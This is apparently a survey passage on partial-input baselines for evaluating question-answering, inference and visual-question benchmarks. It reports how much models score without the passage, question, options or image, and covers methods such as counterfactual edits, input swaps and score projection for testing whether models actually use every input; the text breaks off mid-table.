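For *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), two annotators examined 100 SQuAD questions and judged that 69% had a unique answer even without the paragraph. Many people could answer "What causes precipitation to fall?", but not "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?", because it doesn't name the university.

A question can have a unique answer that a model can't produce, so the format may not be the whole explanation. In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) trained the language model BART to write answers to SQuAD questions without the passage. BART no longer had to find a span, but it still got only 1.5% right. It scored between 23% and 30% on three other question sets, partly because about 30% of the test questions in those sets resembled training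 questions, compared with 1% in SQuAD. Training BART on SQuAD's passages beforehand raised its SQuAD score only to 1.8%.

Later language models have done better in some tests. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), small models answered between 11% and 40% of SQuAD questions without the passage. Versions trained on anonymised text, which extends CNN's masking from the test to the training data, scored below 2%. But *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports only 2% to 6% for several versions of OLMo, most of them larger than those small models. Differences in scoring or the choice of questions probably explain part of the gap.

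The same OLMo models scored between 52% and 56% without the passage on SQuAD 2.0, a later version with some questions that can't be answered from the passage. The prompt included an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if a question could not be answered, which is the correct reply to those questions. A model can therefore get a high score without the passage, even with no information about the subject, by giving that reply.

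Answer options can also raise a blind score. *NovelQA* (2024) contains questions about whole novels, in multiple-choice and free-form versions. Without the text, GPT-4 scored 60.9% with options and 34.3% in free form. Answering 34.3% of the questions correctly and guessing uniformly among four options on the rest would give a score of about 51%. The other 10 points could come from recognising answers that GPT-4 could not produce, or from ruling out implausible options.

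SQuAD's passage-only score has a clearer upper limit, because a model that can't see the question has to give the same answer to every question about a paragraph. With 4.6 questions per paragraph and a different answer to each, it could be exactly right at most 22% of the time. QANet scored 10.9%, about half that. Asking several questions about each paragraph therefore limits what a model can guess from the passage, much as pairing each question with two photographs limited question-only models on VQA v2.

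### Advice on reporting, and what later papers did

Kaushik and Lipton recommended that anyone introducing a reading dataset or model report question-only and passage-only scores. Researchers often claimed that their new models matched questions to passages better, but without these baselines, a higher score might only mean that a model had become better at guessing from the passage. Kaushik and Lipton also advised researchers to check how much of the passage a model needs. They argued that fill-in-the-blank datasets call for particular caution because a program can generate one and many papers can use it before anyone has looked closely at the questions.

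Kaushik and Lipton speculated that publishing incentives worked against this advice. They thought a paper introducing a dataset might be more likely to get into a conference if it left out a baseline that made the dataset look easy. They also thought that because reviewers want new model designs, researchers might do better with an attractive story about why a design works than with experiments that could disprove it. The Children's Book Test is a counterexample, since Hill and colleagues published high question-only scores in the paper that introduced it.

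The practice spread slowly. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) surveyed 75 datasets for reading comprehension and for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Three papers introducing datasets in 2018 reported partial-input baselines or similar checks, as did seven in 2019. For 36 of the datasets, nobody had published any such check. Schlegel and colleagues link the increase to earlier papers on entailment and on misleading sentences added to SQuAD passages, so Kaushik and Lipton's contribution to it is hard to determine. Like Kaushik and Lipton, they urged builders of new datasets to report partial-input baselines, which take little effort and work for almost any task.

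Some recent benchmarks routinely report scores with and without the passage. On the free-form questions in *OKBench*, the open model Gemma 3 27B scored 17.2% without the article and 89.8% with it. Its low score without the article is easier to interpret than QANet's on SQuAD, because Gemma could write any answer instead of having to select one from random words.

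## Exam-style reading questions answered from world knowledge and answer options

The models that Kaushik and Lipton tested learned mostly from the datasets themselves. Since then, researchers have usually started from a language model pretrained on a large amount of general text. Such a model may have learned that Google is a search engine or that Make-A-Wish helps sick children, and reading exams written for people contain questions about both.

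### Exam scores without the passage

Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, trained BERT, an early pretrained model, on several sets of questions without their passages, but tested it on unaltered questions with their passages. The passages might have helped or confused BERT, which had not been trained to use them, so these are not pure blind scores.

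| Test set | Chance | Trained without passages | Trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, middle school exams | 25% | 48.1% | 75.6% |
| RACE, high school exams | 25% | 51.5% | 64.7% |
| DREAM, dialogues from English exams | 33.3% | 41.9% | 62.8% |
| MC500, short fictional stories | 25% | 38.7% | 69.3% |
| MCScript, stories about everyday activities | 50% | 76.8% | 87.7% |

Some of this success requires no knowledge. Always choosing the longest option scores 35.0% on MC500, which is most of the way from chance to BERT's 38.7%, but only 29% on RACE. MCScript's high score is partly by design, since many of its questions require common sense about activities such as ordering a pizza.

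In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) trained and tested ELECTRA, a pretrained model, without the passages on three datasets with four options per question. RACE++ adds college-level questions to RACE, COSMOSQA tests common sense, and ReClor tests logical reasoning at graduate level.

| Test set | Options only | Question and options | Everything |
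|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 41.8% | 57.3% | 85.0% |
| COSMOSQA | 57.4% | 68.5% | 84.5% |
| ReClor | 49.0% | 51.8% | 69.8% |

In the *STARC* experiment, people scored 39.5% on RACE without the passages, well below ELECTRA's 57.3% on RACE++. But ELECTRA had trained on about 100,000 questions of this kind, so part of its lead could come from learning the exam writers' habits.

To see how much of the blind score depended on such habits, Liusie and colleagues tested the models on datasets not used to train them. A model trained on RACE++ questions and options scored 54.0% on COSMOSQA, more than twice the chance level. A model trained on RACE++ options alone scored 21.4%, slightly worse than guessing. ELECTRA's ability to match a plausible answer to a question carried over to the new dataset, but what it had learned about options alone did not. On ReClor, by contrast, adding the question raised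 the options-only score by less than 3 points, so nearly all of the blind success came from the options.

The same group then studied spoken material. In *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) trained two models on RACE++, one with passages and one without, and applied them to other tests.

| Test set | Chance | Blind | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|
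| RACE++ | 25% | 59.1% | 86.8% |
| COSMOSQA | 25% | 52.8% | 73.2% |
| ReClor | 25% | 38.0% | 48.8% |
| DREAM | 33.3% | 46.1% | 86.0% |
| IBM-Debater, transcribed speeches | 50% | 50.0% | 65.0% |

In IBM-Debater, a model must decide whether a speech argues for or against a proposal. Each topic has equal numbers of speeches on both sides, so knowing the topic cannot help. With only the first fifth of the text, the model still scored 64.5%, almost as much as with all of it, probably because speakers state their side at the start. The "full" text was itself cut to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), about half the length of an average speech.

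Some professionally written exam questions can also be answered without the passage. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) reports passage-free scores between 48.6% and 51.4% at four levels of difficulty, compared with 59.4% on RACE++. The paper treats the similar scores across levels as evidence that the higher levels are harder because the reading is harder. That is plausible, but the model's full-input score fell from 90.4% at B1, the lowest level, to 56.9% at C1, where the passage added only 5.5 points. This small gain may reflect the model's weakness with difficult texts more than anything about the questions.

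### How many options world knowledge leaves open

An average blind score does not tell an exam writer which questions to fix. Liusie and colleagues therefore measure how uncertain the passage-free model is about each question. The model gives each option *a* a probability p(a), from which they calculate the entropy H and the effective number of options N:

H = −Σ_a p(a) × log₂ p(a)

N = 2^H

If the model assigns equal probability to four options, H is 2 bits and N is 4. If it assigns all the probability to one option, H is 0 and N is 1.

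One RACE++ question asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. The passage mentions "Her sister Emma". Without the passage, a reader can't know the answer but can tell that David is unlikely. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Option | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Sue | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Emma | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Jenny | 0.32 | 0.01 |
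| David | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Entropy H | 1.76 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Effective number of options N | 3.4 | 1.2 |

Without the passage, each girl's name contributes 0.32 × 1.64 = 0.53 bits and David contributes 0.04 × 4.64 = 0.19 bits. The total entropy is 1.76 bits, equivalent to choosing among 2^1.76, or about 3.4, equally likely options. World knowledge has therefore reduced the effective number of options from four to about 3.4. The passage lowers the entropy by 1.52 bits. Liusie and colleagues use this reduction to estimate how much the passage contributes, which they call its mutual information with the answer.

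A low N means that the model is confident, not that it is correct. The models were slightly overconfident at first, so the researchers rescaled the probabilities until the average probability of the top option matched the models' accuracy. To check the measure on people, they had three graduate students answer the 100 questions with the lowest entropy and the 100 with the highest, without the passages. The students got 92% of the first group right and 32% of the second, so the questions that the model guessed confidently were mostly easy for people too.

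A flagged question can still be a good one. One of the low-entropy examples asks which word is closest in meaning to "scorched", and a student who picks "burned" without the passage has shown vocabulary knowledge that an English exam might reasonably test. Graduate students also know more than many exam candidates. In a few cases, the passage made the full model less certain, sometimes because it contradicted common knowledge. A question whose answer contradicts common knowledge tests reading well because a guess from world knowledge would be wrong.

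### Options without the question

ReClor showed that many questions can be answered from the options alone. *Artifacts or Abduction* investigates how, testing four open language models, including LLaMA-2 70B, on three sets of four-option questions: ARC (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). The models received 5 to 25 solved examples and then chose among the options of a new item without seeing its question. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, they did better than always choosing the most common answer letter.

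Among the larger models, LLaMA-2 had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a machine wrote the wrong ones. A smaller model, T5, scored 72.1% after training on HellaSwag's options, so the human-written and machine-written answers must differ in style. On ARC, the trained T5 did no better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The larger models' success on ARC therefore probably came from their pretraining rather than from simple patterns in the dataset.

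To check whether the models had memorised the test, the researchers restored the question but replaced all four options with the correct answer, left them blank, or removed them. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could then choose it reliably, and none did much better than they would have by always choosing the most common letter. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the letters, but weaker evidence that they had not memorised the answers. A model that recognised the wording of the right answer from its training data would fail all three tests but still succeed when shown the original options.

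In the next experiment, models saw each option alone and judged whether it was true or false. A model that marked two options as true, one of them correctly, got half a mark, as if it had guessed between them. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they saw the options together, so comparing the options must have helped. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison did better with single options, which fits the difference in style.

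A model can sometimes infer a missing question by comparing the answer options. One ARC item has four options about something turning into heat, gas or other kinds of matter. LLaMA-2 inferred the question "What happens to the energy stored in a piece of wood when it burns?" The actual question asked what happens to a burning log. When a model wrote its own question from the options and then answered it, its accuracy on ARC and MMLU was close to its accuracy when it answered from the options alone. Replacing the model's question with a random one from the test lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases.

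An annotator checked 100 of the ARC questions LLaMA-2 inferred. Of these, 28 matched the original in meaning, 57 were answerable but different, and 15 had no answer among the options. Answering the matching questions would always lead to the right option, and answering the different ones would do so 29% of the time. Together these give a score of about 45%, of which the matches contribute 28 points.

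Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, seem to do this more often. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. They then read samples of three other models' reasoning. When the reasoning included a guess at the missing question, the guess matched the original in 83% of cases where the final answer was right and 9% of cases where it was wrong.

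The researchers argue that options-only success is not always a flaw, since reconstructing a question can take more skill than answering it. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, and they could not rule out leaked test items. They also found superficial guesses. One question about demonstrating a heat-producing reaction offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Seeing only the options, one model correctly chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer guessed correctly.

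### More wrong options, and none

Harder tests have not necessarily fixed this. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. MMLU-Pro has ten options instead of four, and the extra wrong options, written by GPT-4 Turbo, gave the trained model more clues to the right answer. After correction for chance, it scored 19% on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro.

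Filtering did not reliably help either. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag on which untrained models guess less accurately from the options. The trained model scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. A filter based on one way of guessing can leave other patterns in place, as Onishi and colleagues had found with Who-did-What.

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options. The model writes an answer, and a second model compares it with the correct one. On a set of mathematics problems, this grading had an agreement score of 0.97 with a rule-based checker, where 1 is perfect agreement, while multiple-choice results for the same problems scored 0.26. Switching to written answers also changed the ranking of several models on other tests.

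Removing the answer options can lower scores a great deal. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares twelve models on medical exam questions with and without options and finds that accuracy is 31.3 points lower without them. Not all of that drop comes from losing clues in the options, because recalling an answer is harder than recognising it. But *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, also finds that large models do much better when they can reason after seeing the options, and attributes this to information in the options. Requiring free-form answers removes this information, but models can still use world knowledge.

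### When answering without a passage is the goal

Some researchers want a model to answer from world knowledge. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, called this closed-book question answering, as in an exam where students must answer from what they have learned, without looking things up.

Researchers pretrained the T5 model to fill in missing words in ordinary text, then trained it to answer questions without consulting any documents. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 29.1% for a version with 220 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) to 50.1% for one with 11 billion. Further training on restoring missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences raised the larger version's accuracy to 60.5%. On WebQuestions, the best version scored 42.8%, slightly more than the best system that could search for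 its answers.

These scores are probably too low because the scoring required an exact match with a listed answer. When the researchers examined 150 answers marked wrong on another question set, Natural Questions, only 62% were actually wrong. One reply gave an actor's full name instead of the shorter one on the list. Counting such answers as correct and excluding questions that nobody could answer as worded raised the score on that set from the mid-thirties to 57.8%. A low blind score on free-form questions can also result from strict marking.

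A high closed-book score shows what a model knows, but it is a problem for a test meant to measure reading. If the passages come from Wikipedia or another public source, models may have already seen them in pretraining. The test's blind score can then rise with each generation of models even though the questions stay the same. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, the largest model trained on ordinary text answered more than three times as many SQuAD questions without the passage as the smallest. *NanoKnow* (2026) finds the same trend on SQuAD and Natural Questions, and also finds that a relevant passage gives larger models a smaller relative improvement. A blind score that was low in 2018 may therefore no longer be low.

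Fact-checking tests that supply evidence have this problem too. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that, without seeing any evidence, models judged claims more accurately than chance on every dataset tested. Supplying the correct evidence improved accuracy by at most 20 points.

### Long documents with a no-context control

Recent models can process whole books, and tests of this ability often include a control in which the model answers without the document. *LongBench v2* (2024) has 503 four-option questions about documents ranging from about 8,000 words to far more than 128,000. Most of the five models in the control scored between 25% and 30% without the documents, which the paper describes as comparable to guessing. GPT-4o scored highest, at 33.1%, which is too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be luck on this many questions.

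| GPT-4o on LongBench v2 | With documents | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 50.1% | 33.1% |
| One document | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| Several documents | 44.0% | 25.6% |
| Tables and other structured data | 51.5% | 18.2% |

The overall gap is 17 points, but results differ widely between tasks. On questions about one document, GPT-4o kept almost two thirds of its above-chance accuracy, perhaps because some of the novels and reports were in its training data. On questions about several documents, it did no better than guessing. It scored below chance on structured data, but that task had only 33 questions, of which it answered 6 correctly.

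Blind scores are lower on free-form questions. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a set of 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDF documents. Six models given only the questions answered between 9.1% (Claude Haiku) and 15.2% (GPT-5) of them correctly. The paper attributes about 3 points of the 11.2% average to lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, such as which of two lesson plans suggests a lower instructor ratio. It attributes the other 8 to facts the models remembered from public documents. The builders chose documents that earlier benchmarks had not used, but those documents may still have been in the models' training data.

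Questions about literature are harder to protect from being answered with prior knowledge. In *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026), a model without the text answered 44.1% of questions about a literary work correctly, while one of the systems with access to the text reached 91.5%. The test also required supporting quotations, and the model without the text never produced a fully accurate set. Requiring exact quotations may be a useful check, since remembering a plot is much easier than remembering the wording of the text.

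Some controls are hard to interpret. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tests how well models understand online discussions. Eighteen models averaged 35.4% when they saw only a thread's title or opening post, compared with 43.9% on the full benchmark with the replies. The paper concludes that the topic alone is insufficient. But if chance were 25%, the models would have kept more than half of their above-chance accuracy without the replies. The comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different selections of questions.

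Other builders use the control to discard questions. For *RECON* (2026), three models attempted 1,604 questions without the case files that contained the answers. The builders removed the 190 questions that at least two models answered correctly, leaving 1,414. They had told the models to abstain unless they were confident, so the filter probably missed questions that a model could often guess correctly but was unsure about.

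### Invented, altered and newly published passages

Models cannot answer questions about invented people from memory. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) uses artificial biographies, and both models in its control failed when given the questions without the biographies. These models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but a larger model would have had no more chance to learn about an invented person before the test was published. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) describes a related method, RIKER, which generates documents from a list of facts. Researchers therefore know the correct answers in advance and can produce new documents if they suspect the old ones have leaked. Models can still answer some questions about invented passages using common sense.

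Altering a real passage, for instance by moving a famous battle to another year, makes the remembered answer wrong. This separates memory from reading but also makes the reading harder. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models did better when a document agreed with what they had already learned. The difference was up to 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B and grew with longer documents. A model that fails on an altered passage may have understood it and still given the answer it remembered.

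Newly published text avoids that conflict, and the news articles in *OKBench* produced a low blind score. But the advantage of new text lasts only until the next models train on it. LongSocialBench compared discussions from 2008 to 2018 with others from early 2026 and found that models did not consistently score higher on the older ones. However, the older threads came from Stack Exchange and the newer ones from Hacker News. If the Stack Exchange questions were harder, that could have hidden the benefit of having seen them before. A fairer comparison would use old and new threads from the same site.

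## Experiments on what a partial-input score proves

A blind score alone doesn't show that models need the full input to pass a benchmark, even if the score is low, or that models given the full input ignore part of it, even if the score is high. People tend to draw these conclusions, and researchers have designed experiments to test both.

### Clues in the hypothesis

Much of this work uses natural language inference, also called textual entailment. Each item pairs a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", with a hypothesis. The system labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true.

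SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs, takes its premises from photo captions. Crowd workers read each caption and wrote a hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. This hypothesis-only baseline labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. To write a contradiction, workers often used a word such as "nobody" or described the people in the caption as sleeping. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer, often because the worker had added a reason.

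Hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to their labels. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers given only these hypotheses were more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test set into Easy items, which their blind classifier got right, and Hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But the blind classifier scores zero on the Hard items by construction, so a model that gets most of them right must be using something else, most likely the premise. The Hard items may also be unusual cases that would be more difficult even for a model that made full use of both sentences.

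### When the blind model fails

Feng and colleagues built two versions of SNLI to show why it is risky to treat a blind model's failure as evidence that a dataset, or the Hard part of one, is sound. Researchers had begun to make this inference. For the first version, Feng and colleagues made three copies of every item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the label word, such as "Entailment". A hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence with three different labels, so it can't beat the chance level of 33%. A model with both inputs can copy the answer from the premise and score 100%.

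A premise-only baseline would expose that trick. In the other version, they added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the pair determined the label.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

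Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label. On a dataset of just these nine pairs, premise-only and hypothesis-only models both score 33%. A model with both inputs scores 100% by memorising the table, without understanding any language. Adding the code words to real SNLI sentences leaves the ordinary clues in place, so a hypothesis-only model could still beat chance on those sentences.

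Feng and colleagues looked for patterns like this in real data by giving a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for BERT with the whole premise. The gain of 4.5 points amounts to 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the last noun of the premise is "camera". With that word, BERT correctly chose contradiction, probably because people in the training captions tend to smile at cameras.

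Feng and colleagues call such patterns artifacts because the extra word looks useless to a person. This seems right for "camera" but less so for "train", which they pair with the hypothesis "A boy is playing with toys" in another example. Trains are common toys, so the word is real evidence, and some of the 15% may come from sensible inference on very little text.

Choosing items that defeat blind models has the same weakness. SWAG, a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a scene, uses wrong answers selected to fool a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT then solved the test easily with the full input. Feng and colleagues suspect that SWAG was only hard enough to fool those classifiers, although BERT may also have been much better at the task. A low blind score can also mean that the blind model was too weak to find the clues, which is one reason Brown and colleagues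 train theirs on the test set itself.

### When the blind model succeeds

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* gives the example of a ScienceQA item that asks for the capital of Wyoming and shows a map with Wyoming highlighted. The options are Phoenix, Baton Rouge, Honolulu and Cheyenne. A model can take the state's name from the question and ignore the map, or it can recognise the state on the map and pick the matching capital without the question. Both routes lead to Cheyenne, so researchers can't tell from a correct answer to the full item which one the model took. A blind model's success shows only that the first route exists. To find out which route a full-input model uses, researchers have to change the item so that the routes lead to different answers.

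In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on SNLI with and without the premises. It scored 91% with them and 70% without. They then selected test items that the hypothesis-only model or a simple model based on word counts had answered correctly. They rewrote each item's premise by hand so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis unchanged.

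One hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl is walking an ox in a green field, so the label is contradiction. In the new premise, she is sitting on an ox carrying her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment.

They edited the premises of 300 SNLI items, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. One wrote the edits, and the other labelled the edited items without seeing the intended labels. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answers and get most of these items wrong. The full-input RoBERTa, which had not trained on any edited items, did much better.

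| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, so RoBERTa was clearly using the premise. The word-count model, which also saw both sentences, scored only 16%, so the edits had not introduced obvious new word clues. Srikanth and Rudinger repeated the experiment with 300 items from a related task, which is to judge whether an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa scored about 75% on the edited items and 82% on the ordinary test.

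The 73% is still well below RoBERTa's 91% on ordinary SNLI items, so the clues may have overridden the premise in some cases. Accuracy was lowest when a neutral item became an entailment. Neutral hypotheses often contain an added detail, such as a reason, and this clue remains after the edit. But the new premise must also support every detail of the hypothesis, which may make these items harder even for a model that ignores the clue.

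In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of test by replacing each premise with one from a randomly chosen item, which usually makes the two sentences unrelated and the correct label neutral. They counted how often a model changed its original answer of entailment or contradiction. On RTE, a small inference dataset, models trained for the task changed their answer after at least 97% of swaps. On MultiNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI, they did so after 47% to 82% of swaps, depending on the model, so some models often kept an answer that the new premise didn't support.

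Elazar and colleagues also added swapped pairs to the MultiNLI training data of one model, T5-large. This raised the share of abandoned answers from 71.5% to 99.7%, while accuracy on the ordinary test stayed at 89.3%. Two models with the same benchmark score can therefore depend on the premise to very different degrees. But the retrained model may have learned little more than to spot unrelated sentences, since it was trained on the same kind of swap that the test used. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also pass by checking whether the two sentences share words.

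Elazar and colleagues ran the same test on VQA v2 with two models, BLIP and ViLT. Both changed their answers after about 64% of image swaps and 89% of question swaps. By their own measure, this means the models attend more to the questions, although they interpret it as attending more to the images. Some unchanged answers were legitimate, because in 4 of 25 image swaps they checked by hand, the model's original answer was still correct for the new image.

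### Measuring whether a model combines its inputs

Another way to study a full-input model is to remove the effect of combining the question with the image, and see how much accuracy it loses. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, do this with a calculation on the model's scores. Let f(q, v) be the score that a model gives to a particular answer for question q and image v. They run the model on every question with every image, including pairs that don't belong together, and replace each score with

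projection(q, v) = average of f(q, ·) over all images + average of f(·, v) over all questions − average of f over all pairs

The first term depends only on the question and the second only on the image. The third corrects for counting the overall average twice. Of all scores that add a term from the question to a term from the image, the projection has the smallest total squared error relative to the original model's scores. Hessel and Lee then recalculate accuracy with the projected scores. A test set of 500 items requires 250,000 runs of the model.

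Suppose a test has two photographs, one of a lamp that is on and one of a lamp that is off, and two questions, "Is the lamp on?" and "Is the lamp off?" A perfect model gives "yes" a score of +1 when that answer is correct and −1 when it is not.

| | Photograph: lamp on | Photograph: lamp off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the lamp on?" | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Is the lamp off?" | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

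If the first question and the lit lamp are coded as 0, and the second question and the unlit lamp as 1, the answer is "no" exactly when the codes differ (an exclusive-or). Each question has one "yes" and one "no", and so does each image, so a question-only or image-only model scores 50%. The projection of every cell is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, so the projected model scores "yes" and "no" equally, and accuracy falls from 100% to the 50% expected from guessing.

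Suppose another model gives "yes" scores of +3 and +1 for one question and −1 and −3 for the other. The question averages are +2 and −2, the image averages are +1 and −1, and the overall average is 0. The projection reproduces all four scores, for example 2 + 1 − 0 = 3. This model uses the image, but the image has the same effect on the score for both questions.

The projection can also preserve correct answers that depend on both inputs. If each input has one yes/no feature, there are 16 possible rules for the answer. Hessel and Lee found that a sum can reproduce all of them except exclusive-or and its opposite. One of the other 14 is "yes only if both features are present", which a model cannot always apply using only one input. This matters less in more complicated cases. With three features in each input, they tried more than five million random rules and found none that a sum could reproduce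 perfectly.

They applied the projection to LXMERT on VQA v2 and on GQA, a set of questions that require reasoning about a scene. They also applied it to several models that classify social media posts with pictures.

| Task | Original model | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 70.3% | 40.5% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% |
| Sentiment of Twitter posts | 80.9% | 80.7% |
| Popularity of Reddit posts | 64.2% | 64.1% |

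On VQA v2, the projection reduced LXMERT's accuracy to slightly below the 44.3% of a question-only model. Nearly all of LXMERT's advantage over question-only models must therefore have come from combining the question with the image.

On six of the seven social media tasks, the projection made almost no difference. The best model for Twitter sentiment could combine the text and the picture, and it scored almost five points higher than a simpler model that could only add their effects. That comparison alone would suggest that the gain came from combining them, but the projection kept the whole advantage. Hessel and Lee caution that this result describes particular models on particular datasets. The posts may still contain combinations of text and picture that a better model could use.

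### Image-only shortcuts

The question-only baseline prompted many of the changes to visual benchmarks, so their builders mostly guarded against text shortcuts. In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) checked 23 benchmarks for shortcuts in both inputs. They replaced the image, the question or both with those from another item, and took the majority answer of three open models. They swapped images instead of blanking them because models don't normally receive blank images and may behave unpredictably when they do. Researchers also swap images to test radiology models.

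| Benchmark | Everything correct | Image swapped | Question swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (English) | 84% | 37% | 72% | 31% |
| SEED-Bench | 75% | 37% | 50% | 30% |
| AI2D, science diagrams | 77% | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| GQA | 65% | 32% | 7% | 6% |
| POPE | 90% | 56% | 50% | 50% |

On MMBench, the models scored 72% with the right image and the wrong question, 41 points above their score with both swapped. A question-only baseline would have revealed little wrong with the benchmark. Madaan and colleagues argue that efforts to remove text shortcuts unintentionally introduced image shortcuts. Only four of the 23 benchmarks appeared to require both inputs.

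The answer options probably explain much of the image-only success. In one of the paper's examples, the picture shows two animals and the options are competitive, parasitic, symbiotic and predatory. The swapped question asks where a giraffe is, but the options make it obvious that the original asked about the animals' relationship. A model that infers the question from the options still has to interpret the picture. A high image-only score therefore weakens the claim that a benchmark tests whether models follow the question much more than the claim that it tests vision. GQA's questions were not written with answer options, which may be why the image alone is almost useless there.

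Averages can hide shortcuts in either input. On questions about photographs from COCO, the models scored 26% with the image swapped, the same as with both inputs swapped. But they scored 54% on questions about the relative location of objects and 4% on counting questions. The low counting score may be a side effect of swapping. A model asked to count the dogs in an unrelated photograph may correctly answer "0", which would be wrong for the original photograph.

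*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* tries to diagnose individual items instead. For 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, five people answered with only the question and options, and five with only the image and options. The researchers counted an input as sufficient if at least three of the five people given it answered correctly. They labelled an item redundant if each input was sufficient by itself, as with the Wyoming question, and synergistic, meaning that it needs both inputs, if neither was.

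The researchers then tried to predict these labels from the answers of 14 models under the paper's four prompt conditions. Comparing the models' accuracy on each item across conditions gave the human label for 41.5% of items, compared with 25% for a random choice among the four labels. A statistical method that also estimated each model's ability, each item's difficulty and how the relevant information was divided between image and text reached 61.3%, so even with 14 models the diagnosis of a single item is often wrong.

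Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels. If five people guess independently between two options, there is a 50% chance that at least three are right, which is enough for the researchers to count the input as sufficient. With four options, the chance is about 10%.

### Using the wrong part of the image

POPE, one of the four benchmarks that appeared to require both inputs, asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 300 POPE questions. The models scored between 94% and 98% with the photographs. When a plain black image replaced each photograph, six models scored 50% or 51%, and the other scored 57%.

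Most of these scores probably don't come from random guessing, although they look like it. The supplement to *Seeing without Looking* reports detailed results for a version of the test that also offered "unknown" as an answer. With the black image, four of the models answered "no" to every question. That answer is correct for a black image, and it was also correct for about half of the original photographs.

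The models still scored between 76% and 81% with three quarters of the photograph blacked out. To find out what they were using, Lan and colleagues took questions whose correct answer was "yes" and edited the object each question was about.

| Edit to the photograph | Share of "yes" answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 93–99% |
| Object's own pixels blacked out | 67–94% |
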